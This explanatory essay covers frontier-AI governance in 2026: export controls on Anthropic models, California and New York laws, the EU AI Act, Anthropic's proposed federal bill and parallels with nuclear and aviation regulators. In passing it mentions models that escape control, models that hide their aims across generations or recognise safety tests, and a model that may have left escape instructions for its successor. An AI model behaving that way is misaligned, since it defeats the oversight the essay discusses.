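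On 29 September six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on what the White House calls "super intelligence". They promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. Two months later, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) still described American AI legislation as largely stalled.

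### The export controls of June

Ten days after Trump signed the order that disclaimed licensing, his Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two of Anthropic's models. An official told Axios that another company had claimed it could bypass the safeguards on Claude Mythos 5. The administration asked Anthropic to pause the release, but Anthropic did not. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Amodei that Mythos 5 and a second model, Claude Fable 5, would be subject to export controls. The controls applied to every location outside the United States and every foreign national inside it.

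Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers, including Americans, presumably because it had no quick way to check their nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. It notes that Anthropic called the flaw narrow and said it had received no detailed written case for the government's position. Two weeks later the department let the company supply some "trusted" American firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The new letter, which Tech Policy Press quotes, also exempted foreign employees of those firms and of Anthropic.

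A federal official had therefore blocked a frontier model over a safety worry, although the legal basis was doubtful. The government published neither the order nor its reasons. According to Just Security, a website on national security law, the most likely authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That act lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and officials have often used this power against sales of chips to China. It is doubtful that the act extends to AI models that people use over the internet, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. The rules apply when someone releases controlled technology to a foreigner, and the department's export bureau has said that potential access is not a release. A customer who asks Claude a question receives an answer but never has a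 copy of the model.

Trump's order did not prevent Lutnick from acting. Its sentence ruling out licences applies only to one section, and another section leaves agencies' existing powers unchanged.

Export controls are also unsuited to the danger that Anthropic's prospectus describes. They restrict who may use a model, so Lutnick's letter did not stop Anthropic from training new models or from running Mythos 5 internally with American staff. Limiting a model to American users would not make it any safer if it escaped human control.

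Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the government's action a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts". Opponents of giving officials the power to block models can cite the episode as a preview of how they would use it. Supporters can reply that officials already have a crude version of that power, with no published test and no clear way for a company to answer the charge. The supporters' argument seems stronger, because the crude version would remain if no law were passed.

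### State and European law

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to that office, such as a loss of control that injures someone, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in immediate danger.

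The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

SB 53 requires developers to file reports but gives no authority the power to block a model. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble SB 53, which removed the prohibition. From 1 January 2027, the act will require developers to publish safety plans and to report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

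Neither prohibition would have created a licensing system, so officials would have had to learn about a dangerous model and then sue. But they would at least have had a rule to enforce, and the legislatures of two large states had each voted for such a rule.

Illinois also has a law, SB 315. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups it with the other two as transparency legislation. Trump signed an order against the patchwork of state AI rules in December 2025, according to a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, which only Congress or the courts can override.

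The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a power of refusal. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk", a category that includes loss of human control. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. These duties have applied since August 2025. The National Law Review reported that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems.

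Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the duties. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This is formally a request, but a developer that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of sales, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

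European officials can use this power over models on sale in Europe. They do not license models in advance. A company could also withdraw from the European market and continue its work in San Francisco. Keeping a model off the market may protect Europeans fairly well from dangers such as biological weapons or fraud, but it would protect them much less from a model that escaped its developer's control in another country.

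### What Anthropic has asked for

In the same month the Commerce Department blocked its models, Anthropic asked Congress to create a lawful way to do something similar. The company said in response to the export letter that it supported a power to block unsafe models under "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

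Amodei wrote that frontier models should have to pass technical tests and audits, as aircraft do under the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and that the government should block or reverse the release of any that fail. He thought such rules would have been premature in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. He also foresaw a time when the most powerful systems would resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft and become "a threat to humanity rather than 'just' a threat to public safety". Stricter rules might then be necessary. Four months after he wrote this, his company described to investors the same threat that he had assigned to that later stage.

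Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. That computing threshold is a tenth of California's, so it would cover more of the models that developers have learned to train with less computation. These companies would have to assess four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. They would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator to review it.

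Anthropic proposed that a reader of the public version of those reports should be able "to reach a similar overall conclusion about the level of risk" as someone who has seen everything. Its own August report met that demanding standard only loosely, since METR found the private figures on the speed of research less reassuring than the public summary.

Anthropic offered Congress several options for giving a government agency the power to block a model. The agency might fine a developer, forbid it to release further models until it fixed a violation, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. But one suggested safeguard would prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment of the danger. Under that safeguard, it could step in only if a required report was missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the developer or evaluator had found a significant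 risk of catastrophe.

This safeguard would have ruled out a letter like Lutnick's. It would also make the agency depend on evaluators, and Anthropic concedes that a mature evaluation industry does not yet exist. Companies might seek out lenient evaluators, so the framework suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

By October the company had turned the menu into a draft bill and circulated it in Congress, and Politico published it. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* reported the threshold for blocking a model as more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. This closely follows the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53. The threshold sounds high for a consumer product, but it is tiny compared with the danger described in the prospectus.

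Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Under the June framework, imminent danger had instead been a reason to let the agency act first and go to court afterwards. A danger that builds up over several generations of models, each slightly better at hiding its aims, might not look imminent until it was too late to stop.

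The draft would also have overridden some state laws. In June Anthropic had said that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal rules were at least as strong as its framework, and critics could fairly say that the draft failed that test. Anthropic replied that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. In 2024 the company had also tried to limit when officials could act. It asked California's legislators to cut back SB 1047's provisions for enforcement before any harm had occurred, and they largely did.

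Amodei (2026) asked for more in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the industry as a whole. The government could block risky training as well as release. A company would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, notes that Anthropic already follows a 14-day version of this wait voluntarily.

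Authority over training matters because some of the worst dangers could arise before a company releases a model. A developer can use a new model for its own research, as Anthropic does, before the public knows the model exists. Amodei still rejects a general pause. He considers it infeasible, and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

### Regulatory capture and the new Congress

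David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes an industry bending regulation to its own advantage. The argument is usually that a large company supports costly rules because its smaller competitors cannot afford to comply.

That version does not fit the June proposal very well, whose thresholds exempt any developer that has neither $500 million in AI revenue nor a $1 billion research budget. A better version is that the speed limit slows every leading developer, which makes it harder for the ones behind to catch up, and Anthropic is at or near the front. But the company told investors that its business depends on AI taking over more of its research, and the same rule would slow that change. Anthropic could gain from the plan and still be right about the danger. Congress can deal with part of the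 problem by letting someone other than Anthropic write the rules.

Safety advocates and Sacks want opposite things, and their opposition leaves Anthropic's proposals with few allies. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that the proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, are more willing to regulate, but Trump can veto what they pass. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the veto threat as a reason to settle on light rules. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses, so a federal power to refuse models is unlikely before 2029 unless Trump changes his mind, either on his own or because of an accident.

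The new majority will find it easier to get information. In August House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, including one about whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. They also wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath, but only the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, could arrange that, according to *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 27 October Pallone, Lofgren and Raskin wrote to five AI companies with a 48-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's 15 days, but the companies were also free to ignore it.

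All three are the senior Democrats on committees that deal with AI, and they are likely to become chairs in January, which would give them the power to issue subpoenas. Lofgren's office said in its release announcing the letter, carried by Targeted News Service, that there was "no question now that Congress must act" on gaps in AI governance. A subpoena would make a company disclose an incident, but would not make it withdraw the model.

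### A reactor company sells shares

Other dangerous industries have had both kinds of oversight for decades. A drug company warns investors that its medicine may harm patients, and the Food and Drug Administration separately decides whether doctors may prescribe it. Nuclear power works the same way, and the case of Oklo shows how little the two kinds of oversight depend on each other.

Oklo is a California company that designs small nuclear reactors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was its chairman for several years. In 2020 Oklo applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a licence to build and run its first reactor, in Idaho. The NRC may grant a licence only if the reactor would adequately protect public health and safety, and the applicant must supply the evidence. In January 2022 the NRC turned Oklo down because the company had left large gaps in its account of possible accidents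 and of which parts of the reactor mattered for safety.

Two years later Oklo went public by merging with a listed shell company, which required filing a registration statement with the SEC. The statement disclosed the refusal and included a warning that Oklo had no licence for any reactor and might never get one. The SEC let the statement take effect, and in May 2024 the company listed in New York and received about $306 million. The shares lost more than half their value on the first day.

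Oklo could still sell shares after the NRC's refusal, but it needed the agency's approval to build. Its investors had to decide only whether the company was worth the price. They could leave the safety of people in Idaho to an agency that had nuclear engineers and could refuse permission to build. Anthropic's investors read a graver warning, but no agency had the power to block its models.

The NRC refused Oklo's reactor because the company had not shown that it was safe, and did not have to prove that it was dangerous. Anthropic's October draft would instead require the government to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Under the NRC's approach, Anthropic's admission that its models may recognise a safety test might be enough for a refusal.

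This is also the best argument against copying the NRC. Engineers understand how reactors fail and can calculate much of what would happen in an accident, but nobody has an accepted test that shows an AI model to be safe, so a rule that demanded one could amount to a ban. Supporters of a ban would not mind, but they should argue for it openly. Licensing is also expensive. NuScale, another designer of small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million preparing its application to the NRC. Sacks has a point here, because Anthropic could easily afford that sum and few young companies could.

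Amodei's chosen model, the FAA, has a different weakness. It let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes before the agency grounded the aircraft in 2019. Private evaluators could fail in the same way if AI companies choose and pay them. But the FAA had the power to ground the aircraft, and once it did, no airline could fly it in the United States until Boeing had fixed the fault.

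### Anthropic's internal checks

Without a public authority to decide, Anthropic itself decides whether to stop building AI. Amodei wrote in November that the company believes it can build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Anthropic's structure is supposed to make such a promise more credible than one from an ordinary business.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic may put safety ahead of profit without breaching its duty to shareholders. Delaware law leaves the balance largely to the directors. A court will accept an informed decision by directors who have no personal interest in it, unless no sensible person would approve it. This protects directors who delay a model for safety's sake, and gives almost as much protection to those who decide that releasing it serves humanity better.

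The Long-Term Benefit Trust's main power is to choose members of Anthropic's board. Its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, could in principle appoint directors willing to halt a dangerous project. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders, acting with the employees, can overrule the trust. He expects the founders largely to run the company indefinitely through their special voting share. The trust takes over only once enough founders have left, and even then he thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety.

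The founders' control can help safety if they judge the danger correctly. Impatient shareholders cannot force out directors who delay a model or vote away the company's public benefit status, a change that requires only a majority of the votes under Delaware law. But if the founders misjudge the danger, neither the shareholders nor the public can correct them, and most of the founders' wealth and reputation depend on that judgment.

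Anthropic warned in the prospectus that these arrangements may hurt shareholders, since the company can make decisions that do not maximise the value of their investment. The rules on risk factors required this warning as well as the one about humanity. A buyer who thinks Anthropic puts safety first therefore has a reason to pay less for the shares. The trustees owe no duty that a member of the public could enforce in court, and they have no authority over Google, OpenAI or SpaceX.
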